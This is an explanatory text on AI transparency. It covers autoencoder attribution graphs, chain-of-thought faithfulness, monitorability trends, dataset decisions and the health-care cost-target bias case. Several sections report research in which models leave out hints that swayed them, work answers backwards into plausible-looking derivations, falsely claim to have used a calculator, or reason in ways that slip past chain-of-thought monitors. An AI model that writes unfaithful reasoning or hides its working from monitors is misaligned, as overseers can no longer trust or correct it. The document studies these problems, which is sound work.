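Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found one reason why attribution graphs can make bad predictions. Many autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two features, and the top three scores are 3.0, 2.0 and 1.9. If an experiment lowers the second score by 0.2, the usual graph predicts that this feature falls from 2.0 to 1.8. But 1.8 is now the third-highest score, so the autoencoder sets that feature to zero and keeps the feature with 1.9, which it had previously set to zero.

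Across five public pairs of autoencoders for small Pythia models, removing one feature changed the feature selection of the next layer's autoencoder in 74–89% of cases. Li then built a graph that repeats this selection after each change. On one pair, the graph reduced the typical error in predicting the next layer's features from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

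But the improved graph was worse at predicting which verb form the model would produce. The sudden jumps exaggerated the change in the model itself, so much of the instability comes from the autoencoder. An accurate description of how the autoencoder's features change can predict the model's behavior poorly.

Li's percentages apply to autoencoders with a fixed number of features and to the complete removal of a feature. When Li reduced a feature by only a tenth, the selection changed in 19–25% of cases. For an autoencoder that keeps every positive score, features that appeared or disappeared accounted for only about 5% of the change. Anthropic's replacement for Claude uses a separate threshold for each feature. Jumps can happen there too, but Li's results don't show how often.

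Graphs also add up contributions, but features don't always combine by addition, just as income and deposit didn't in Ben's case. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed different combinations of features from several models and measured the effect. For verb forms in a Mistral model, adding up the effects of single features explained about 98% of the variation. But they found some interaction in all 57 settings they tested. When they tried to steer models on hard exam questions, accounting for pairs of features improved their predictions considerably.

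### What happens when someone rewords the prompt

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether small changes in wording alter explanations. In their example, a safety auditor reads the features activated by a request about growing a pathogen in a culture. After someone replaces words with synonyms, the top features are about workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

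Researchers compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features that appear in both sets by the total number of distinct features across the two sets. If 14 of the 20 features stay the same, the overlap is 14 ÷ 26, or 0.54. The table gives the average overlap across layers for sparse autoencoders.

| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence reworded |
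| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Such tests can only show a minimum drop in overlap, because nobody can try every rewording. Ladner and Althoff therefore also took a range of activations that covers the reworded inputs and proved an upper limit on how far the replacement could differ from the original anywhere in that range. For GPT-2, this limit grew in later layers. The largest differences the team found also grew, so the increase wasn't only due to the limit being too loose.

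Researchers trained an autoencoder with these limits in mind and reduced the guaranteed maximum difference by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2. Even then, they could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay the same. The guarantees cover one layer at a time, because the proof method can't yet handle a whole language model.

Some of the changes may be legitimate, because a faithful explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, and replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next token in 21% of cases. The results show that an auditor shouldn't treat a list of active features as a safety check unless she has tested it on reworded requests, but they don't prove that faithful explanation is impossible.

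### Finding a fault with a partial explanation

An incomplete explanation can still lead an engineer to a fault. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, for example, researchers could check the explanation's prediction in the fine-tuning data.

One of these replies was in Russian, to a distressed message in English from someone who was drinking vodka at night. The word "vodka" wasn't needed to trigger the Russian. A feature for Russia was already active before that word, and when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also looked at four more conversations, in which the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Each time, their tool's descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model began to use it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

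The model seemed to have learned to guess the user's "real" native language from faint clues. The team suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the fine-tuning data and found such examples.

The team needed the model's activations and its training data. They didn't need to know what the rest of the network was doing, trust every sentence the tool had written, or rely on the model's own account of its reasons. A bank that rents a model through the internet would have noticed the Russian replies, but it wouldn't have had the activations or the training data.

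## Can a language model report its own reasons?

A language model can write reasons for its answers, and they are sometimes accurate, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether they are. A bank without access to a model's activations can still ask the model why it recommended refusing Ana's application. The model produces its reply one token at a time, just as it produced the recommendation, and nothing in this process forces the stated reasons to match what led to the recommendation.

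An explanation that the model writes after its recommendation can't have influenced the recommendation. A *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, can influence the answer because the model generates each word based on the text so far. Many researchers therefore treat it as showing how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. But the model may have chosen its answer before writing the reasoning, or something the reasoning leaves out may have changed the answer.

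### Testing an explanation

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change something in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose the software company takes 200 applications that its model approves and adds a remark to each: "The branch manager expects a refusal." The model now refuses 40 of them, and 10 of those 40 explanations mention the remark:

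faithfulness rate = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%

The other 160 applications don't count, because the remark didn't change the result. Some of the 40 might have changed anyway, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the company should also run the original files twice. If 8 of the 200 results change without the remark, then about 8 of the 40 refusals probably had nothing to do with the remark, and their explanations may be accurate even if they don't mention it.

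Even a rate of 100% would show only that the model discloses this one remark. The company can test only for influences it already suspects, so no number of such tests can show that an explanation is complete.

### Hints that models did not mention

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a professor's opinion or a line of data that seemed to come from the answer key. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites their results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, training made a model use such hints more often, but the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

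Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the written reasoning relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful.

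How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. This is a problem for a lender, because a loan file is much more likely to contain an officer's opinion or an earlier decision than information obtained without authorisation.

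These rates depend heavily on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young's second method, which searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because the search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his standard was looser and that the model may have changed in between. The exact percentages are therefore a poor basis for comparing studies, but DeepSeek-R1 left out the hint in at least a quarter of cases in both.

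### An answer worked out backwards

Hint tests compare a model's prompts with its written output, without looking inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, their diagrams of a model's internal steps, to check whether the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote down matched its internal calculation. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it somebody had worked it out by hand and got 4.

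Haiku wrote an ordinary derivation, in which the cosine came to about 0.8 and 5 × 0.8 made 4. The graph showed that the model got the 0.8 by working backward from the suggested answer. It anticipated the multiplication by 5, so it divided 4 by 5. The cosine is about 0.76 (in radians), so the correct answer is 3.

Without the suggested answer, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. On an easier problem, which used the square root of 0.64, Haiku's internal steps did match the ones it wrote. All three derivations looked reasonable. These three examples show that a model can write a false derivation, but not how often this happens.

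### When a model needs its notes

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks the hint experiments make written reasoning look worse than it is. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argues that the hints were too easy. A model can process "the answer is A" while computing a single token, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. If a hint takes several steps to work out, the model has to work through them in its chain of thought, where they should be visible.

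METR tested this on three models with maths problems that they had failed ten times out of ten. Each problem came with a clue. One clue was an email containing a brainteaser and a note that adding 4 to its solution would give the answer to the maths problem. If a model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without writing out steps. Only three of these runs plausibly contained neither the model's steps nor a mention of the clue.

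This is a looser standard than Anthropic's. A chain of thought that worked through the brainteaser step by step but claimed that the steps had come in a dream would pass. When METR required models to mention the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The looser standard suits a supervisor who wants to catch misbehaviour and doesn't need a true account of where the steps came from. METR gave OpenAI's o3 only the maths problem and the other model's response, including its reasoning, and had o3 judge whether a clue was involved. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

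METR's argument is less comforting for Ana, because a model can take in the name of a neighbourhood as easily as "the answer is A" and be influenced by it without needing to write about it. Written reasoning may therefore be useful for detecting a long, complicated plan but much less useful for detecting a simple prejudice.

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read a model's chain of thought do better in practical settings than monitors that see only the model's actions, and that longer chains are usually more informative. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families in which the reasoning misled a monitor even though the model needed it to reach the answer.

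### Models that write less of their reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called written reasoning a promising but fragile way to oversee AI systems. They asked developers to consider how their training and design decisions might affect it. Tests of newer models suggest that this concern was justified.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than it had expected. One is models' need to write down their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For the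 models AISI had tested before, the limit was an estimated 6 minutes.

Models have also gained more control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, depending on the model. OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that can't change its reasoning on request may not be able to disguise it either. AISI has since found that recent models are better than earlier ones at controlling what their reasoning shows, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. Its tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models control their reasoning in ordinary use.

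In Astra's system card, quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 warning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, investigates the causes. Models became better at reasoning without writing out their steps as their *perplexity* fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In the novel example, the three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the perplexity is about 4.6, as if the model were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens each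 time. Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum user called draganover collects evidence for the same link and asks all leading developers to publish their figures.

Some changes in architecture also helped models reason without writing. A model's control over its written reasoning could increase for different reasons, when developers trained it on text from other models or with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards good results. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's March study, in which one small Olmo model lost more than 90% of its control during reinforcement learning. Perhaps the effect depends on what the training rewards.

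OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for whether a monitor would catch a model misbehaving. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. Even so, the company concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

Developers may be able to slow this down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method for training a model to put as much information about its output as possible into its reasoning. On three benchmarks, this made it easier to predict from the reasoning whether a model would behave safely. Such reasoning would help a supervisor, but it can predict a refusal very well and still omit the cause.

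### Asking a model about its own workings

Lindsey and colleagues also compared a model's account of its method with what happened inside it. When Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel calculations, one that put the total somewhere near 92 and another that found that the last digit must be 5. Together they gave the correct answer, 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The model had presumably learned this explanation from schoolbooks and similar texts, while training had produced a different method for doing the sum.

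Models are better at reporting whether they know something than at reporting their reasons. Young cites earlier research in which language models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. Lindsey and colleagues found circuits in Haiku that seem to track how much the model knows, which may be part of the mechanism.

Other self-reports are hard to test because researchers usually don't know the right answer. Later in 2025, Jack Lindsey got around this by planting the internal state himself. He added the activation pattern for a particular concept to Claude models while they were running, then asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it rarely reported a planted thought when there was none. The prompt contained no clue to the concept, so the model must have had some access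 to its own activations. But it missed about 80% of the planted thoughts, so this kind of self-report is too unreliable to use for telling Ana why the model turned her down.

### When users see only a summary

Even a faithful chain of thought doesn't help people who can't read it. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users a summary in place of the full reasoning since its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Google and Anthropic also adopted summaries in 2025. One reason is that a rival can train its own model on the full text, a practice called *distillation*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also presents protecting exact reasoning traces as a matter of cyber safety. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers, as they can with the models in Young's study, can read everything it writes.

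Young measured how much someone would miss by reading only the final answer. In cases where the hint had changed the model's answer, he searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Model | Hint appears in the reasoning | Hint appears in the final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
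| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | about 87.5% | about 28.6% |

Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A more ordinary explanation is that developers train models to give short answers to the question, and nobody had asked these models what influenced them. A word search is also a rough measure. But the gap is so large that a bank keeping only the final answers would lose most of the evidence of such an influence.

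A summary could fall anywhere between the two columns, and a customer who never sees the original reasoning can't check it. If the software company rents a model with hidden reasoning, the loan officer may read a summary of that reasoning, and Ana may receive a letter based on the summary.

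## Which human choices are built into a system, and how can they be found?

People decide what an AI system is for, what it should predict, which answers count as good and when it is ready to use. Outsiders can find some of these decisions in records, interviews and court files. They can rarely find them in the model, because its weights contain the effects of a decision but not the reasons for it.

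Suppose the bank in Ana's case refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 25%. The credit team wanted a limit of 20%, the sales team wanted 30%, and they agreed on 25% in a meeting. Even a perfect account of how the model estimated Ana's risk would not show that the limit was a compromise between the two teams.

### How groups settle what a technology is for

In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed a way to study such agreements, called the *social construction of technology*. Their best-known example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, which worked well for some people and badly for others. Athletic young men admired it because it took nerve to ride, while many women and older people saw a machine that could throw them over the handlebars.

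Pinch and Bijker called this *interpretive flexibility*. It usually ends in *closure*, when one group's view of the technology prevails over the others. For example, inventors first offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it because vibration didn't bother them. When bicycles with air tyres began to win races, the cyclists accepted the tyre as a way to go faster.

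Smith and colleagues, who used the idea in their survey on transparency, doubt that generative AI will reach closure soon, because people use it for medicine, teaching and art. They also repeat a common criticism of the early theory, which treated all groups as equals and so overlooked differences in power. For example, Ana and the other applicants had no one to represent them at the meeting about the 25% limit.

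Technology is still real under this theory, and it isn't arbitrary. A cyclist who hit a stone went over the handlebars, whatever anyone thought of the bicycle. The groups settled how much that danger mattered. The bank's limit also has real effects. If lowering it from 30% to 25% means refusing 100 more people, about 27 of them might have defaulted and 73 might have repaid. The bank can check these numbers against past loans. The credit team will focus on the 27 losses avoided and the sales team on the 73 customers lost, and they can't determine which number should count for more by collecting more data.

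### A health-care model that predicted cost

The choice of what to predict can do more harm than any error in the calculation. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that helps US hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Industry estimates are that such tools score about 200 million people a year.

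For 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large hospital, the team had unusually good access to the model's inputs and scores, the quantity the model was trained to predict, and the patients' later health. The model used the previous year's insurance claims but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

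Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The cause was the *target*, the quantity that the developer trained the model to predict. The hospital wanted to know who needed care, but the model predicted how much a patient's care would cost. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible barriers to care, such as transport,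 childcare, distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices.

Better predictions would not have helped. In a hypothetical example, two patients each have four chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly and costs $8,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,200. A model that predicted both costs to the dollar would rank the first patient higher, although both are equally ill.

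An engineer who inspected this model's weights would find a good predictor of cost. A feature attribution might correctly show that the second patient's score was low because her past bills were small. The weights don't record the hospital's decision to treat the score as a measure of need, so the engineer would have nothing to compare the prediction with. Obermeyer and colleagues found the error by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results.

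Checking the labels for mistakes would not have exposed the problem either, because the bills were real. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost would have counted as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

### What happened when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

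| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

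People often quote a larger rise from the same paper, from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It measures the original gap, and no retrained model produced it.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count could still underestimate the needs of people with poor access to care.

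Doctors made the final choice for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the manufacturer could keep the rest of its training process unchanged.

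The manufacturer's original choice to predict cost was understandable, because the programmes exist partly to save money and cost is easy to measure. It was also no secret. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. In Pinch and Bijker's terms, the industry had reached closure on what it meant for such a model to work, and patients had little say in it. Specialists would therefore have learned nothing new if the manufacturer had published the target. To find the problem, somebody also had to ask whether cost was the right target and have the health records to check.

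Later researchers have used the case to study how to make such choices. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compares possible targets by race before anyone builds the full model. It needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to identify the target with the least bias. But it can only compare outcomes that somebody thought to record.

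*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the choice of inputs. An extra input can do harm when the target is a poor substitute for what people want to know. For example, patients who live far from a hospital may go less often, so adding distance as an input could improve predictions of cost while making the score a worse guide to health.

### Labels, ratings and rules of behaviour

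Developers of language models make similar choices, many of them through the people who label and rate examples. The software company in Ana's case, for example, might pay *annotators* to mark old loan recommendations as good or bad. Its instructions would have to cover applicants with irregular incomes. The company could instruct annotators to treat such income as a risk or to average it over three years. The same file could get opposite labels depending on the instructions, and the dataset may include the label but not the instructions.

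In fine-tuning, raters often compare two answers to the same question. A *reward model* learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, the difference between the two scores depends on how many raters prefer each answer:

score of A − score of B = ln(share who prefer A ÷ share who prefer B)

If 70% of raters prefer a cautious answer and 30% a direct one, the difference between the two answers' scores is ln(70 ÷ 30), or about 0.85. If 90% prefer the cautious answer, it is about 2.2. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. With enough of this training, the model will nearly always give the cautious answer in both cases, so a user can't tell from its answers whether 10% or 30% of the raters disagreed.

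The instructions given to raters are another human choice built into a system. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers told the contractors to put helpfulness first when rating answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Few outsiders would have guessed this difference from the model's answers.

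Some developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic has published a "constitution" for its models since 2023, and OpenAI a "Model Spec" since 2024. These documents let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated intentions. They don't show whether raters applied the rules or how the developer handled cases where two rules conflicted.

Someone also has to decide when a system is good enough to release. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed people who build AI for health, farming, lending and other fields where mistakes can hurt people. Many of them said that consumer products such as advertising software typically aim for 70–75% accuracy, but that every extra percentage point was crucial in their own work. One described a patient who could go blind because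 a model had missed an eye disease. If a developer published only that a system was 75% accurate, readers would not know who had decided that was enough or which people they had in mind.

### Decisions made in a hurry

Many consequential choices hardly feel like choices to the people who make them. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed 18 people who created well-known datasets. One had worked on C4, a dataset filtered with a word list that removed African American Language far more often than other text. The C4 team took the list from the web and left it unchanged because editing it would have meant applying their own beliefs about what was obscene.

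Using the list unchanged meant applying someone else's beliefs. C4's creator later called the filter "very poor and boneheaded" for its purpose. At the time, the team thought the filter probably wouldn't hurt the model, since most benchmarks don't mention sex. Their choice of benchmarks therefore made the filter seem harmless. None of the nine people on the project was mainly responsible for the dataset.

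Limited resources or legal concerns determined other decisions. The makers of a video dataset of people assembling IKEA furniture wanted a balance of men and women but ended up with too many men, because they were short of time and money and didn't want to throw away recordings. Google's legal department let the C4 team publish only instructions for recreating its cleaned dataset, not the dataset itself. According to C4's creator, Google didn't want to appear to rate some web pages above others.

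Orr argued in October 2026 that the laws on training data miss the human choices behind it. A list of a dataset's contents gives little insight into why someone included them. Documentation that presents improvised decisions as a tidy account also hides that people could have decided differently, so readers don't know what to contest. For example, someone who reads that C4's makers "removed obscene content with a standard word list" might take this for routine cleaning.

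The reasons for a choice matter more for some purposes than for others. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs the contents of the dataset, and Obermeyer's team found the bias without knowing how the manufacturer had chosen its target. But people need the reasons to judge whether a developer was careless, and knowing them helps engineers avoid repeating a mistake.

### How small data problems grow

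Sambasivan and colleagues found that early decisions about data often set off a chain of problems that surfaced much later, which they call a *data cascade*. They interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa between May and July 2020. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

| Source of the cascade | Share of interviewees | Example or typical consequence |
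| --- | --- | --- |
| Messy conditions in the physical world | 54.7% | A traffic camera moves in the wind, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A model of poaching learns from records that omit most attacks |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | A team has to find new data or give up the project |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | A team has to discard all or part of a dataset |

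In the poaching case, the developers learned about the missing attacks only after wildlife patrollers disputed the model's predictions. Following those predictions could have concentrated patrols in the wrong places. Cascades caused by physical conditions sometimes took two or three years to appear. For example, a team might train an eye-disease model on spotless images and find much later that specks of dust make it fail.

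The interviewees usually knew that data quality mattered, but publications and promotions came from work on models. Clients expected impressive results and were reluctant to pay for careful data collection. An auditor who asked only which dataset a team had used would miss these pressures.

The 92% figure applies to these interviewees and can't be generalized to all AI projects, because Sambasivan and colleagues found participants partly through personal contacts and relied on self-reports. Still, the accounts were consistent across countries and fields, so the problem is unlikely to have been confined to a few careless teams.

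### Ways to recover a decision

An investigator who wants to know why Ana's bank chose a limit of 25% has several places to look.

| Method | What it might reveal | What it might miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision log | The date, the people present and the rejected limits of 20% and 30% | Anything that staff didn't recognise as a decision or didn't want to write down |
| Interviews | The argument between the two teams | Details that people have forgotten or now describe more flatteringly |
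| Fieldwork | How the argument actually went, and who gave way | Meetings before the observer arrived or behind closed doors |
| Information requests | Contracts, emails and assessments, if a public body holds them | Most private companies' files, and conversations that left no document |
| Court disclosure | Internal emails and testimony under oath | Decisions that never lead to a lawsuit, and evidence that stays sealed |
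| Whistleblowers | Documents that the bank would never release | Whatever the whistleblower couldn't see or chose to leave out |

The log is the only one of these that the bank can start before anything goes wrong. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of tools for documenting datasets, reports that researchers favour documentation largely because it helps them trace automated decisions. The Shorenstein Center, a research centre at Harvard, adds that writing documentation can prompt people to reflect on their choices. Impact assessments, in which an organisation tries to foresee harm before it uses a system, often draw on such records. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues, 2024) reports that the discussions around an assessment also give people a chance to object. But a log can't contain an alternative that nobody considered, and a developer who saw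 cost as the obvious target might not have logged that choice.

Interviews can fill some of these gaps, as the story of C4's word list shows, but they work less well where secrecy is greatest. Most of Orr and Crawford's participants worked at universities and non-profits, and employees of private companies were generally reluctant to talk. An investigator at the bank would do well to interview the credit and sales teams separately, since each may remember its own role too favorably.

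Fieldwork doesn't rely on memory, but it takes months and requires the organisation's permission. The pandemic prevented Sambasivan and colleagues from watching their interviewees at work. People may also behave differently while a researcher is in the room.

Information requests work only if the files still exist. Techdirt, a technology news site, reports that California police agencies began destroying misconduct records when it became likely that a new law would make them public. Those records did not concern AI, but an agency could also destroy records of an embarrassing algorithm.

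A court can order a company to keep its files and hand them over, although the company may resist by claiming secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that courts shouldn't accept such claims without scrutiny, because secrecy can also hide design choices that benefit the company at the public's expense. They suggest starting with error rates, which a company can disclose without revealing its method. If the rates differ greatly between groups, the company would have to justify the pattern or disclose more.

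This is a sensible way to decide where to look, but the result depends on what counts as an error. If a court had measured the health-care model's errors against cost, it would have found little difference between Black and White patients and might have stopped there. To find the disparity, it would have had to measure the errors against health.

Whistleblowers can expose choices that no outsider would think to ask about. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of internal documents. Journalists learned from them that Facebook's ranking system had for a time treated an emoji reaction, including an angry one, as worth five "likes". Somebody had chosen that weight, and it affected what billions of people saw. But whistleblowers risk their careers, and because they choose what to copy, an investigator needs other evidence to put the documents in context.

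### The cost of keeping records

Developers can object that a full record would be expensive. A team may make hundreds of small decisions a week, and a start-up has fewer people to write them down than a large company. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar objection to a California bill that would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works in their training data. It argues that the necessary information often doesn't exist and that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies.

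This argument is stronger for copyright lists than for decision logs. A developer may have no way to find out who owns an image, but it can easily record why it chose a target while the people who made the choice are still available. It can also be selective, because the target, the labelling instructions, the cut-offs and the release standard are more important to record than the name of a variable.

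The more serious objection is that people may write records for show. Orr borrows the phrase "transparency theater" from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek for disclosures that only give the appearance of compliance. Staff who expect a court to read their log may let a lawyer write it, or settle difficult questions by phone. Honesty can hurt people even without a lawsuit. One dataset creator told Orr and Crawford that reviewers copy a paper's limitations section into their reasons for rejecting it.

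An organisation can make a log of its design choices harder to fake by requiring staff to write each entry before they see the results and to include the options they rejected. A hash can fix the date of an entry, but it can't show that the entry is true. Investigators can then compare the log with old versions of the code and with what different employees remember.

Even a short, unflattering entry can be useful. The health-care company could have written, in a minute, "Target: next year's total cost, as a measure of need. Alternatives tested: none." A hospital that read this before buying the software would have known to compare the scores with its patients' health.

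## What changes between the trained model and the service people use?

A decision log describes a system as it was built, but companies keep changing AI services after release. They can change how a service behaves without changing the model's weights, by editing its instructions, settings or surrounding software. They can also switch to a different model under the same name.

### One request, step by step

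Suppose the loan officer presses a button to have Ana's application assessed. In a typical product, several things happen before a recommendation appears:

1. The software company's program assembles the prompt. It starts with the system prompt, adds Ana's figures and searches the bank's lending manual for relevant passages. It may also add *memory*, which means notes saved from earlier sessions.
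2. The program sends this text to the model developer's computers through an *API*, a connection that lets one program use another. It also sends the name of a model and settings such as how long the model should reason.
3. Safety filters, which are often smaller models, check the request. The service may then *route* it, meaning that it chooses which model will answer.
4. The model writes its answer. It may call a tool, such as a calculator, and continue once the result is in its prompt.
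5. The software company's program takes the risk estimate from the answer, compares it with the 25% limit and shows a recommendation. Each company logs some of what happened.

If the search in the first step returns last year's rule on irregular income, the same model with the same system prompt could give Ana a different answer. The officer may have no way to notice this, because each participant sees different parts of the process.

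| Part | Loan officer | Software company | Model developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Rarely sees it | Wrote it | Receives it with each request |
| Retrieved passages and memory | Only if the product shows them | Sees them | Receives them, but not the passages the search missed |
| Which model answered | Only if the product shows it | Sees the name the API returns | Knows |
| Safety filters | May see a refusal or notice | May get a reason | Knows |
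| The model's reasoning | A summary at most | Often only a summary | Can see all of it |
| The 25% limit | Sees the recommendation | Knows it | Doesn't see it unless it is in the prompt |

The developer would see none of this if the software company downloaded the weights and ran the model itself, and Ana sees none of it either way.

The filters can react to text that the user never typed. Anthropic says the filters on its Fable models also scan memory, files and search results. When a filter blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older Opus model answers instead, and the user sees a notice and a label. Companies that use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Anthropic marks the answer so that these companies can tell what happened, but the loan officer finds out only if the software company passes this on.

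A model card covers little of what changes between the trained model and the service people use. Sidhpurwala and colleagues therefore want companies to publish system cards that also describe how a product uses the model.

### Two failures at Grok

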